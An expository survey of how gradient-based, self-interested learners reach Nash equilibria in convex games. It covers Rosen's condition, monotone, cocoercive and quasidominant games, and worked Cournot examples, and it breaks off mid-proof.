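# How self-interested learners reach equilibrium in convex games, and what changes when they are not alike

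## The game, its equilibrium and what each player can observe

A convex game models several decision-makers whose choices affect one another. Each player chooses from a continuous range of options, such as how much to produce or how to divide traffic between two roads, and has a cost that depends on its own choice and everyone else's. The game is convex because, when the other players' choices are fixed, each player's cost is a bowl-shaped function of its own choice. A player who keeps moving downhill therefore cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally lowest. Economists use these games to describe markets, and engineers use them for road, data and electricity networks.

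The theory began in the 1950s and 1960s with the question of whether such a game has a stable outcome. A later question is whether players who know very little about the game, care only about their own cost, and adjust their choices each round will reach that outcome, and how quickly.

### The definition

There are N players. Player i picks an action x_i from a set X_i, and x_-i stands for the actions of everyone else. The set X_i is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. It is also closed and bounded, so it includes its own edges and does not run off to infinity. Player i then pays C_i(x_i, x_-i), a continuous function that is convex in x_i for every fixed x_-i:

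C_i(λy + (1 − λ)z, x_-i) ≤ λ C_i(y, x_-i) + (1 − λ) C_i(z, x_-i), for all y and z in X_i and all λ between 0 and 1.

The definition requires only that C_i vary continuously with the other players' actions, and most of the difficulty in the subject comes from how weak that condition is. Many authors use payoffs instead of costs and call the model a concave game, which changes only the sign.

Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, give three examples from this broad class. The first is traffic routing, where each player splits a load over several paths and each link costs more per unit as its total load grows. The second is a market in which firms choose quantities. The third is any finite game in which players may randomise. A player who mixes over k moves chooses a point in a simplex (the set of probability vectors of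 length k), and its expected payoff is linear in that point, hence concave. The finite games for which John Nash proved his existence theorem in 1950 are therefore a special case, as *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) also notes.

"Self-interested" here means that player i tries to lower its own cost C_i and gives no weight, positive or negative, to anyone else's cost. "Local information" means that player i acts on what it can observe itself, without a coordinator and without seeing the other players' cost functions. Papers differ on how much a player can observe, and *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2019) allows very little. A player sees only the value of its own cost after each joint action. It does not know the formula for that cost, cannot see the other players' actions or action sets, and cannot communicate.

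### Two firms in one market

A small instance of the quantity-setting market, which economists call Cournot competition, is enough to show most of the ideas. Two firms sell the same good. Each brings between 0 and 3 units to market, production is free, and the good sells at a price of 3 minus total output. A firm's cost is its revenue with the sign reversed:

C_i = −x_i(3 − x_1 − x_2).

With the rival's output fixed, firm i's cost is an upward-opening parabola in x_i, so the game is convex. Firm i's gradient, which here is the slope of its cost in its own output, is 2x_i + x_j − 3, where j is the rival.

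A Nash equilibrium is a joint action x* from which no player can lower its own cost by moving alone:

C_i(x*) ≤ C_i(x_i, x*_-i), for every player i and every x_i in X_i.

In the two-firm market, the equilibrium is (1, 1), where the price is 1 and each firm's cost is −1. If firm 1 alone raises its output to 1.5, the price falls to 0.5 and firm 1's cost rises to −0.75. If it instead cuts its output to 0.5, the price rises to 1.5 and its cost is again −0.75.

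Both firms could do better than they do at the Nash equilibrium. Their joint cost depends only on total output Q and equals −Q(3 − Q), which is lowest at Q = 1.5. Splitting that output evenly gives each firm a cost of −1.125. But at (0.75, 0.75) each firm's gradient is −0.75, so each can lower its own cost by producing more. If one firm switches to its best reply of 1.125, its cost falls to about −1.27 and its rival's rises to about −0.84. So even when a theorem guarantees that learners converge to a Nash equilibrium, some other joint action may be better for every player.

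### A test that uses only gradients

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing x*_i with every alternative in X_i. Convexity allows a shorter check. For differentiable costs, x* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

⟨∇_i C_i(x*), x_i − x*_i⟩ ≥ 0, for every player i and every x_i in X_i.

Here ∇_i C_i is the gradient of player i's cost with respect to its own action, and the angle brackets denote the inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). The condition means that no player has a feasible move whose inner product with its own gradient is negative.

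Suppose a move has a negative inner product. Because X_i is convex, the player can take a small part of that move without leaving the set, and a small enough part lowers its cost, so x* is not an equilibrium. Conversely, a convex function never lies below its tangent, so C_i(x_i, x*_-i) is at least C_i(x*) plus the inner product. If the inner product is never negative, no alternative has a lower cost.

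When an equilibrium lies in the interior of the action sets, the test reduces to setting every gradient to zero. For the two firms that means solving 2x_1 + x_2 = 3 and x_1 + 2x_2 = 3, which gives (1, 1). At an edge the gradient need not vanish. Suppose a regulator caps each firm at 0.8 units. At (0.8, 0.8) both gradients are −0.6, so both firms would like to expand, but every move still open to them is a cut, and the product of a cut with −0.6 is positive. The point passes the test. (Each firm's cost is then −1.12, so the cap makes both of them better off than they are at the unrestricted equilibrium.)

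Mathematicians usually stack the players' gradients into one vector, the joint gradient F(x), and combine the N conditions into a single inequality, ⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every joint action x. Adding the players' conditions gives this inequality, and letting x differ from x* in only one player's action recovers that player's condition. Problems of this type are called variational inequalities. They have a large numerical literature, and much of what researchers know about learning in convex games comes from methods for solving them.

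### Why an equilibrium exists

J. B. Rosen proved in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) that every game of this type has at least one Nash equilibrium. He also gave a condition under which there is only one, and a dynamic model in which players move towards it.

The existence proof turns the equilibrium into a fixed point. Start from any joint action x and consider the sum

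S(x, y) = C_1(y_1, x_-1) + … + C_N(y_N, x_-N).

Each term is one player's cost if it switches to its part of y while the others stay at x. Let B(x) be the set of all y that minimise this sum. Since y_i appears only in the i-th term, B(x) consists of every combination of the players' best replies to x. Each of the two firms has a single best reply to each rival output, so B maps (x_1, x_2) to ((3 − x_2)/2, (3 − x_1)/2). Only (1, 1) maps to itself.

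B(x) may contain many points, so the proof needs a fixed-point theorem for maps whose values are sets. Shizuo Kakutani published one in 1941. It applies to a map from the points of a closed, bounded, convex region of finite dimension to subsets of that region. If the images are non-empty and convex and the map has a closed graph, then some point x* belongs to its own image. The graph of B is closed if, whenever y^k is in B(x^k) for each k and the two sequences converge to y and x, y is in B(x). Here the images are non-empty because a continuous function reaches its minimum on a closed and bounded set. They are convex because S is convex in y, and the graph is closed because the costs are continuous. So some x* lies in B(x*), which means that every player is playing a best reply. *Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games* (2022) gives the same argument in a few lines for more general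 spaces.

An equilibrium may not exist if either main hypothesis is dropped. Suppose two players choose numbers between −1 and 1, where player 1 has cost (x_1 − x_2)² and player 2 has cost −(x_1 − x_2)². Player 2's cost is concave in its own action, so its best replies to x_1 = 0 are −1 and 1, but nothing in between. There is no equilibrium because player 2's best reply is always an endpoint away from player 1, and player 1 then does better by moving to that endpoint. Without boundedness, even a single player with a convex cost may have no best action. For example, if the cost is e^(−x) on the whole real line, increasing x always lowers it. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour allow unbounded action sets and therefore assume separately that an equilibrium exists.

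Rosen's theorem also covers games in which the players share a constraint, for example when two firms ship through one pipeline. Each player's options then depend on what the others do. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (Calderón and Cotrina, 2023) shows that this case reduces to an ordinary game between two fictitious players. One picks x to be as close as possible to y, and the other picks y to minimise S(x, y). At an equilibrium of that game, x equals y, and this common point is an equilibrium of the original game. The learning results in this literature mostly assume that each player's set X_i does not depend on the other players' choices.

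The proof offers no practical way of finding x*. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, proved that computing even an approximate equilibrium of a general concave game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which researchers know no efficient general method. The result holds even if each payoff is a low-degree polynomial, strongly concave in the player's own action, so that a player always has exactly one best reply. If some simple rule that is easy to compute took players close to equilibrium in a moderate number of rounds in every convex game, anyone could simulate the players and so solve a PPAD-complete problem efficiently. Fast convergence theorems therefore need a further condition on how the players' costs interact, usually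 that the joint gradient is monotone.

### One round of play

In the learning problem, the players play the same game repeatedly. In round t, all players simultaneously choose their actions x_i(t), and the joint action x(t) determines each player's cost. Each player then receives some feedback and uses it to choose x_i(t + 1).

With gradient feedback, player i learns ∇_i C_i(x(t)), the slope of its own cost at the actions just played. With cost-only feedback, it learns only the number C_i(x(t)). Gradient feedback is also called first-order feedback, and cost-only feedback is also called zeroth-order, bandit or payoff-based feedback.

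Suppose the firms play (0.5, 1.5), so that the price is 1. Under gradient feedback, firm 1 learns that its gradient is −0.5 and firm 2 learns that its gradient is 0.5, so firm 1 should raise its output and firm 2 should cut it. Under cost-only feedback, firm 1 learns only that its cost was −0.5. It can divide by its own output to work out that the price was 1, but the right direction also depends on how steeply the price responds to its output. If the price falls by 1 for each extra unit it sells, its gradient is −0.5 and it should expand, but if the price falls by 3, its gradient is 0.5 and it should cut back. A firm that knows this slope can calculate its gradient from the price and its own output, without seeing its rival's output.

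In an intermediate case, Mertikopoulos and Zhou let players see their gradients with random errors that average out to zero. At the low-information end, *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games* (Bervoets, Bravo and Faure, 2018) studies a rule for players who see only their own payoffs and need no knowledge of the game.

A learning rule is uncoupled if it uses a player's own cost function and the play that player has observed, but never the other players' cost functions. Following one's own gradient is uncoupled, but solving the equations for (1, 1) in advance is not, because it requires both firms' cost functions.

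### Measuring how well the players do

The most common yardstick is regret. After T rounds, player i's regret is its total cost minus the total cost of the best single action in hindsight, with the other players' actions left as they were:

Reg_i = Σ_t C_i(x_i(t), x_-i(t)) − min over x_i in X_i of Σ_t C_i(x_i, x_-i(t)).

A rule is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is calculated as if the other players would not have reacted to a different action. Two firms that always play (0.75, 0.75) each build up regret of about 0.14 per round, because each would have earned more by expanding while its rival stayed at 0.75. Yet both earn more in every round than they would at the Nash equilibrium.

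Regret is a total over all rounds. To describe where the players end up, researchers look at the last iterate, x(T), or at the average iterate, the mean of x(1), …, x(T), and the two can behave very differently. Suppose both firms start at zero output and each subtracts two thirds of its gradient from its output in every round. They jump to (2, 2), then back to (0, 0), and keep alternating forever. The average iterate converges to the equilibrium, (1, 1), but each firm's average cost is +1 per round instead of the equilibrium cost of −1, because at (2, 2) the price is negative and the firms pay to get rid of their goods. Mertikopoulos and Zhou point out that, in any game, players' payoffs come from the actions they actually take. Convergence of the last iterate is therefore the stronger and more useful result, and usually the harder one to prove.

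Low regret does not guarantee that play settles either. Suppose the firms alternate between (2, 0) and (0, 2). The price is always 1, and each firm's cost alternates between −2 and 0, averaging −1. The best fixed output against a rival who alternates between 0 and 2 is 1, which also gives an average cost of −1. Over any even number of rounds, both firms therefore have zero regret, yet they never play the equilibrium or get closer to it.

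This pattern is an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion than Nash equilibrium. Suppose a device draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and tells each player its part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, before the draw, no player would rather commit to one fixed action while the others follow the device. Formally, the expected value of C_i(x) is at most the expected value of C_i(x'_i, x_-i) for every player i and every fixed x'_i. A fair coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) qualifies, by the same arithmetic as above. It would fail if the firms could reconsider after the draw, because a firm told to produce 2 would know that its rival was producing nothing and would prefer 1.5. Any record of T rounds defines such a distribution, with weight 1/T on each round, and a player's regret divided by T is exactly its expected gain from switching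 to its best fixed action. So when all players have no regret, the record of their play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Two meanings of "symmetric"

The literature uses "symmetric" for two unrelated things. One is a property of the costs. Collect the derivatives of the joint gradient in a matrix, the game Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j shows how player i's gradient responds to player j's action. If the matrix is symmetric at every joint action, then player j affects player i's gradient just as much as player i affects player j's, and the game is a potential game: one common function has the same own-action gradients as all the players' costs. For the two firms the matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, and the common function is x_1² + x_2² + x_1x_2 − 3x_1 − 3x_2. (It is not the firms' joint cost, which has 2x_1x_2 in place of x_1x_2. Its minimum is at the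 equilibrium, while the joint cost is lowest at a total output of 1.5.)

The other meaning of "symmetric" is that the players learn alike. *Asymmetric Feedback Learning in Online Convex Games* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses "symmetric agents" for players who receive the same type of feedback, and contrasts this with financial markets, where an investment bank sees more than an individual investor does.

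Asymmetry between agents and asymmetry in the game Jacobian can each occur without the other. If firm 1 observes gradients and firm 2 observes only its own cost, the agents are asymmetric, but the game Jacobian is unchanged. If player 1 has cost x_1x_2 and player 2 has cost −x_1x_2, both can run the same rule on the same kind of feedback. But the players' effects on each other's gradients have opposite signs, so no single function has both players' gradients as its partial derivatives.

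In most convergence theorems, "symmetric agents" means that the players have the same kind of feedback, step size, timetable and learning rule. The step size is how far a player moves along its gradient, or its estimate of the gradient, in one update. A common timetable means that every player updates in every round, using fresh information. A common rule means that no player does anything more sophisticated than the others, such as studying their updates in order to steer them.

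A step-size rule can also rely on knowledge that is not local. In their analysis of strongly monotone games, Wang and colleagues have every player use the step size 1/(mt) in round t, where m measures how strongly monotone the whole game is. Because m depends on all the players' costs together, a player who sees only its own cost or gradient cannot work it out directly.

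## Which games let independent learners converge

When every player follows its own gradient, the joint action moves in a direction that depends on its current value. Whether the players reach an equilibrium depends on how that direction varies across joint actions. Game theorists define classes of convex games by restricting this variation. The classes depend only on the players' cost functions, not on how the players learn.

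### The joint gradient and the two parts of its derivative

For the two firms, the joint gradient is F(x) = (2x_1 + x_2 − 3, x_1 + 2x_2 − 3). The game Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of F. Its diagonal entries are the curvatures of each player's cost in its own action, which are never negative in a convex game. (If actions are vectors, each entry of J is a block.) Convexity does not limit the other entries, the cross-effects. For the two firms, J = [2, 1; 1, 2], where the semicolon separates the rows.

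Any square matrix splits into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, J = S + A, where S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. To see what each part does, suppose the costs are quadratic, so that J is constant, and let z = x − x* be the displacement from an equilibrium in the interior of the action sets. Then F(x) = Jz. If the players move continuously down their gradients, z changes at the rate −Jz, and half the squared distance to equilibrium changes at the rate

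−z·Jz = −z·Sz,

because z·Az is zero for every z. At any given moment, S alone determines whether the players are getting closer to equilibrium. A pushes them at right angles to their displacement, so it turns them around the equilibrium.

In the earlier game where player 1 has cost x_1x_2 and player 2 has cost −x_1x_2, J = [0, 1; −1, 0] and S is zero, so the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With J = [1, 2; −2, 1], S is the identity matrix, and the players spiral inwards. For the two firms, A is zero, so they approach equilibrium without circling. The error in their total output shrinks at rate 3, and the difference between their outputs shrinks at rate 1.

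Ordinary minimisation has no counterpart to A, because the second derivatives of a single function form a symmetric matrix. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, trace the main difficulties of learning in games to this difference. When J is asymmetric, gradient-following players can settle into periodic orbits, and a player's cost can rise even while that player follows its own gradient downhill.

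### Potential games and monotone games

In a potential game, J(x) is symmetric at every joint action, so A is zero. Gradient-following players then all descend one common function, the potential, and cannot cycle. But the potential need not be convex. Suppose two players choose numbers between −1 and 1, and player i has cost ½x_i² + 2x_1x_2. Each cost is convex in the player's own action, but J = [1, 2; 2, 1], and the potential ½x_1² + ½x_2² + 2x_1x_2 has a saddle at (0, 0). The game has three equilibria, (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). From almost every start, gradient-following players reach one of the two corners, depending on where they start.

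A monotone game may have an antisymmetric part but must have a well-behaved symmetric one. The requirement is

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0, for all joint actions x and y.

If the costs are twice differentiable, this is equivalent to S(x) having no negative eigenvalue at any x in the interior of the action sets. The game is strictly monotone if the inner product is above zero whenever x and y differ, and strongly monotone with constant m if it is at least m‖x − y‖². Strong monotonicity corresponds to every eigenvalue of S(x) being at least m. Strict and strong monotonicity coincide when J is constant, but not in general. For example, a single-player game with cost x⁴ is strictly but not strongly monotone, because the curvature of the cost is zero at x = 0.

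For the two firms, write d_1 and d_2 for the differences between two joint actions. The inner product is

2d_1² + 2d_1d_2 + 2d_2² = d_1² + d_2² + (d_1 + d_2)²,

which is at least d_1² + d_2², with equality when d_1 = −d_2. So the market is a potential game and also strongly monotone with m = 1. With N identical firms and the same price rule, J has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, and its smallest eigenvalue is still 1. Adding firms does not weaken the condition.

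A strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium. Suppose x* and y* are both equilibria. The gradient test for equilibrium gives ⟨F(x*), y* − x*⟩ ≥ 0 and ⟨F(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≥ 0. Adding these inequalities gives ⟨F(x*) − F(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≤ 0, which, under strict monotonicity, holds only if x* = y*.

The proof shows that there is at most one equilibrium. On bounded action sets, Rosen's existence theorem guarantees that one exists. On unbounded sets, a strictly monotone game may have none, as with a single player whose cost is e^(−x). A strongly monotone game always has exactly one, even on unbounded sets. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) uses this classical result to drop the boundedness assumption.

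### Weighting the players

Monotonicity has an awkward feature: it depends on the units of each player's cost. Multiplying one player's cost by 5 changes none of its decisions, but it multiplies a row of J by 5 and can turn a monotone game into one that is not. Rosen avoided this by allowing a positive weight λ_i for each player. His condition, diagonal strict concavity, requires that some choice of weights satisfies

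Σ_i λ_i ⟨∇_i C_i(x) − ∇_i C_i(y), x_i − y_i⟩ > 0, for all x ≠ y.

With equal weights, the condition reduces to strict monotonicity. Suppose the costs are ½x_1² + 4x_1x_2 and ½x_2², so player 2 ignores player 1 and J = [1, 4; 0, 1]. For the difference d = (1, −1), the unweighted sum is −2, so the game is not monotone. With weights 1 and 5, however, the sum is d_1² + 4d_1d_2 + 5d_2² = (d_1 + 2d_2)² + d_2², which is positive for every nonzero d.

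The uniqueness proof carries over, because each player's equilibrium condition can take its own weight before the addition. Setting y = x* in Rosen's condition and using the fact that x* is an equilibrium gives another useful inequality:

Σ_i λ_i ⟨∇_i C_i(x), x_i − x*_i⟩ > 0, for all x ≠ x*.

The left side is the rate at which the weighted sum ½ Σ_i λ_i ‖x_i − x*_i‖² falls when the players move continuously down their gradients. This decrease is the idea behind Rosen's second result, that the unique equilibrium attracts the players from every starting point. Their ordinary distance from x* may still grow for a while. In the example, players who start at (−1, 1) first move away from the equilibrium at (0, 0), although the weighted sum falls throughout.

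Weighting the players separately requires that each player's options do not depend on the others' choices. If the two firms ship through one pipeline that carries 1.5 units, every split of that capacity is an equilibrium, because each firm would like to expand and neither can. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games*, therefore look for equilibria at which the shared limit has the same shadow price for every player, meaning that a little extra capacity would be worth the same to each. In this example, the only such equilibrium is (0.75, 0.75).

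### Cocoercive and quasidominant games

The turning part A does no harm in continuous time but does in discrete rounds, because a step at right angles to the displacement ends slightly farther out. After one step of size η, the squared distance to an interior equilibrium is

‖z‖² − 2η z·F(x) + η²‖F(x)‖².

The middle term is the progress and the last term is the overshoot. A game is cocoercive if the progress always covers a fixed share of the overshoot:

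⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ c‖F(x) − F(y)‖², for some c > 0 and all x and y.

In a cocoercive game with constant c, gradient steps of size up to 2c never increase the distance to equilibrium. Every cocoercive game is monotone. A strongly monotone game with constant m is cocoercive, with c = m/L², if its joint gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two joint actions. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) places the class between the strongly monotone and the monotone games. The circling game with costs x_1x_2 and −x_1x_2 is monotone but not cocoercive, because gradient steps of any size move the players away from equilibrium. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (2020) treats the exclusion of such bilinear games as the class's main shortcoming.

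A cocoercive game can have many equilibria. For example, if two players share responsibility for supplying one unit and each minimizes ½(x_1 + x_2 − 1)², every pair that sums to 1 is an equilibrium. For this reason, *Optimal Last-Iterate Bounds for Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximation* (2026) tracks the size of F(x) rather than the distance to a particular equilibrium. Strict monotonicity and cocoercivity overlap, but neither implies the other, as *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games* (2020) points out. For example, the game in which player 1 minimizes x_1⁴/4 + x_1x_2 and player 2 minimizes x_2⁴/4 − x_1x_2 is strictly monotone but not cocoercive, because near (0, 0) the progress is of fourth order and the overshoot is of second order.

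Quasidominance limits the size of the cross-effects and ignores their signs. When each action is a single number and J is constant, it requires positive numbers r_i such that

r_i J_ii > Σ_{j≠i} r_j |J_ij|, for every player i.

Each player's own curvature must outweigh the other players' combined effect on its gradient. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *First- and Zeroth-Order Learning in Asynchronous Games*, state a general version of this condition that replaces J_ii with a lower bound on the curvature of player i's cost, and |J_ij| with an upper bound on how fast its gradient changes with player j's action. They prove that a quasidominant game satisfies Rosen's condition. The proof builds a matrix with the curvature bounds on the diagonal and the negatives of the cross-effect bounds off it, then gets the weights for Rosen's condition from a theorem about matrices with this sign pattern.

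The converse fails even in the linear market, which is strongly monotone but not quasidominant when there are three firms. With two firms, r = (1, 1) satisfies quasidominance because 2 > 1. With three firms, each 2r_i would have to exceed the sum of the other two numbers, and adding the three inequalities gives 2(r_1 + r_2 + r_3) > 2(r_1 + r_2 + r_3), which is impossible.

The table sorts the matrices so far, together with the three-player matrix discussed below it. "Rosen" stands for diagonal strict concavity.

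| Game Jacobian | Potential | Monotone | Strongly monotone | Cocoercive | Rosen | Quasidominant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [2, 1; 1, 2] (two firms) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| [2, 1, 1; 1, 2, 1; 1, 1, 2] (three firms) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 2; −2, 1] | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 4; 0, 1] | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| [1, 1; 1, 1] | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
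| [0, 1; −1, 0] | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| [1, 2; 2, 1] | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| [0.1, −2, 1; −2, 0.2, 4; −3, −4, 1.7] | no | no | no | no | no | no |

### Why positive eigenvalues are not enough

The last matrix in the table belongs to none of the classes, yet three players with that game Jacobian J converge if they all follow their gradients at the same small step size. The eigenvalues of J, about 1.81 and 0.10 ± 3.90i, all have positive real parts, which is exactly the condition for a linear system of this kind to converge.

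No weights make the game monotone. If players 1 and 2 both raise their actions by 1 while player 3's action stays fixed, their gradients change by −1.9 and −1.8. The weighted sum in Rosen's condition is then −1.9λ_1 − 1.8λ_2, which is negative for all positive weights. Without player 3, the actions of players 1 and 2 would diverge together. Player 3's reaction prevents this because the antisymmetric part of J is large and rotates the joint action away from that direction before it has moved far.

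Wang and colleagues use this matrix to show that learners who converge at equal speeds can fail to converge at unequal ones. They also describe the eigenvalue test as equivalent to Rosen's condition, but Rosen's condition is stricter. By a theorem of Lyapunov, all eigenvalues of J have positive real parts exactly when PJ + JᵀP is positive definite for some positive definite matrix P. Rosen's condition also requires P to be diagonal, with the players' weights as its diagonal entries. Off-diagonal entries would mix different players' gradients, which rescaling individual costs cannot do.

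Suppose players 1 and 2 choose actions from −1 to 1, but player 3 can move only between −0.1 and 0.1. Player 3 can no longer move far enough to reverse the others' movement, and the game has five equilibria, including (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0.1) and (−1, −1, −0.1). By contrast, a monotone game stays monotone when any player's range shrinks, because its inequality holds for every pair of joint actions.

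### Correlated equilibria under Rosen's condition

A correlated equilibrium is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium. A device again draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player only its own part, but now each player can choose its action after seeing that recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can lower its expected cost by using a rule for changing its recommended action.

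Neyman (1997) showed in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* that if a game has a smooth convex potential (concave when written with payoffs) and bounded costs, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of joint actions that minimise the potential. If the potential is strictly convex and the action sets are closed and bounded, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, played with probability one. Ui (2008) showed in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games* that Rosen's condition gives the same conclusion without a potential, and that each player's weight in the condition may vary with that player's own action.

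Ui supposes that the device sometimes recommends joint actions other than x*. By the inequality that followed from Rosen's condition, the weighted sum of ⟨∇_i C_i(x), x*_i − x_i⟩ is negative at each of those joint actions, so its average over the draw is also negative. At least one player's term must be negative on average. That player can lower its average cost by always moving a small fraction of the way from its recommendation towards x*_i, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

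For example, in the earlier coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2), firm 1 can move a tenth of the way towards 1, producing 1.9 when told 2 and 0.1 when told 0, which lowers its average cost from −1 to −1.09. The coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a game that is both strongly monotone and potential can have coarse correlated equilibria other than its Nash equilibrium. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) describes two-player quadratic games with concave potentials in which such an equilibrium gives a higher payoff than the Nash equilibrium, while no correlated equilibrium does. For finite games, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, characterise when the coarse correlated equilibrium is also unique.

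### Markets, networks and finite games

Quantity competition with linear demand is the easiest case, and it allows considerable asymmetry between firms. Ui considers firms that sell different products, where the price of product i falls by a_ij per extra unit of product j. The game Jacobian J has entries 2a_ii on the diagonal and a_ij off it. If both own-price effects are 1 and the cross-effects are 1.5 and 0.5, then J = [2, 1.5; 0.5, 2]. This is not a potential game, but the symmetric part of J is the same as for the two original firms, so the game is strongly monotone with m = 1. With curved demand, J varies across joint actions, and the test has to hold at all of them.

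Traffic routing has the same form when each path is a single link and the cost per unit on a link rises linearly with its load. Each link contributes a block like the linear market's. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends Rosen's condition and uses the extension to prove that the equilibrium is unique in the Kelly mechanism, where users bid for shares of a network's capacity.

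In network games, whether a convergence condition holds depends on who influences whom. Suppose player i minimises ½x_i² + x_i(kΣ_j G_ij x_j − a_i), where G_ij measures how strongly player j's effort affects player i. Then J = I + kG, where I is the identity matrix. Efforts are substitutes if k is positive, as when a player benefits from its neighbours' research or vaccinations and does less itself. They are complements if k is negative, so that each player's effort encourages the others'. If all N players influence each other equally, with G_ij = 1, the eigenvalues of J are 1 − k and 1 + k(N − 1). With substitutes, the game is strongly monotone whenever k is below 1, however many players there are. With complements, the size of k must stay below 1/(N − 1), which is only 0.1 for eleven players, so large groups tend not to meet the condition.

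*A variational inequality framework for network games* also covers one-way influence. If a single leader affects every other player with k = 0.9 and nobody affects the leader, the game is quasidominant for any number of followers, because each follower's curvature of 1 exceeds 0.9. It therefore satisfies Rosen's condition, but with five or more followers it is not monotone without weights. The paper also shows that quasidominance, which it states in an equivalent form under another name, makes play converge when players repeatedly switch to their best replies.

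Finite games with randomised play mostly fall outside these classes. Suppose two players have expected costs x·By and x·Dy, where x and y are their probability vectors and B and D are matrices. If x changes by u and y changes by v, the inner product in the definition of monotonicity is u·(B + D)v. Replacing v by −v flips its sign, so it can be non-negative for all changes only if it is always zero. This happens only when each entry of B + D is the sum of a term that depends only on player 1's move and a term that depends only on player 2's. Zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors meet this condition, but coordination games do not. Even the games that meet it are never strictly monotone, because expected cost is linear in a player's own probabilities and so has no curvature to outweigh the cross-effects.

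### Games that are nearly potential, and games fitted to data

Real networks are rarely symmetric, and the larger ones often break the usual bounds on influence. *Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies games that are only close to potential games. In these games, a common function gives each player's gain or loss from changing its own action with an error of at most α. For players who each choose a number from the same interval, the paper constructs such a function, with α equal to the squared length of the interval times the largest row sum of the absolute entries of A. This α measures how far J is from symmetric, and it is zero in an exact potential game.

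They then change the players' behaviour slightly, so that a player moves only when its gradient exceeds a threshold proportional to α. If each cost is convex in the player's own action and the step sizes are small enough, play reaches and stays among joint actions from which no player can gain more than 2α by switching, even without monotonicity. A version in which players take turns playing best replies does not need convex costs either.

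The guarantee is more useful the smaller α is relative to the payoffs. In one example, four friends have almost mutual influence on one another. The network breaks the usual bounds, α is 0.33 and the largest payoff is 3.30, so a player could still gain up to a fifth of that payoff by deviating. Adding one very influential member barely changes α but raises the largest payoff to 12.48, so the possible gain falls to about 6% of it. For the circling game on the interval from −1 to 1, the formula gives α = 4. No player in that game can gain more than 2 by switching, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The threshold also depends on a bound over all players' cross-effects, which a player cannot work out from its own cost.

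Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026), in *Learning Parametric Monotone Games*, go the other way and build a monotone game to match observations. The data are samples of the players' costs or of their best replies. One of their methods fits flexible cost functions and adds a penalty wherever the fitted game violates monotonicity at a sample point, which guarantees nothing between the samples. The other uses only costs of the form

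C_i(x) = Ψ(x) + Σ_{j≠i} x_i·K_ij x_j + r_i·x_i + (a term that does not depend on x_i),

where Ψ is a convex function common to all players and the constant matrices K_ij form an antisymmetric whole. Every such game is monotone. Ψ supplies the symmetric part of J and the K_ij supply the turning.

This family contains every monotone game with quadratic costs but not every monotone game, because the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian cannot vary with x. Suppose two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, with costs 2x_1² + x_1x_2² and 2x_2². Their game is monotone, but it lies outside the family because the antisymmetric part of its Jacobian grows with x_2. Bemporad and Tatarenko's method finds a close monotone substitute even if the players who produced the data were not in a monotone game. They suggest checking the substitute by comparing its predicted equilibria with the players' actual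 best replies. An analyst can solve the substitute reliably, even after adding new convex constraints, but whether the real players would converge still depends on their real costs.

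## When every player follows its own gradient

A player with gradient feedback can learn by a very simple rule: after each round, it moves a little way against the gradient it has just seen. If player i played x_i(t) and its gradient there was g_i(t) = ∇_i C_i(x(t)), its next action is

x_i(t + 1) = P_i(x_i(t) − η g_i(t)).

Here η is the step size, and the projection P_i replaces any point outside X_i with the nearest point inside it. For a firm that can produce between 0 and 3 units, a result of 3.2 becomes 3. *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* (2023) describes this rule, online gradient descent, as a canonical no-regret algorithm. When all players use it at once with the same η, their updates combine into

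x(t + 1) = P(x(t) − ηF(x(t))),

where F is the joint gradient and P projects each player's part separately.

### Constant steps in strongly monotone games

The convergence proof uses two properties of projection. First, projecting two points never increases the distance between them. Second, a projected gradient step leaves an equilibrium x* unchanged, so P(x* − ηF(x*)) = x*. By the gradient test, every feasible move away from x* has a non-negative inner product with F(x*), so no feasible point is closer to x* − ηF(x*) than x* is.

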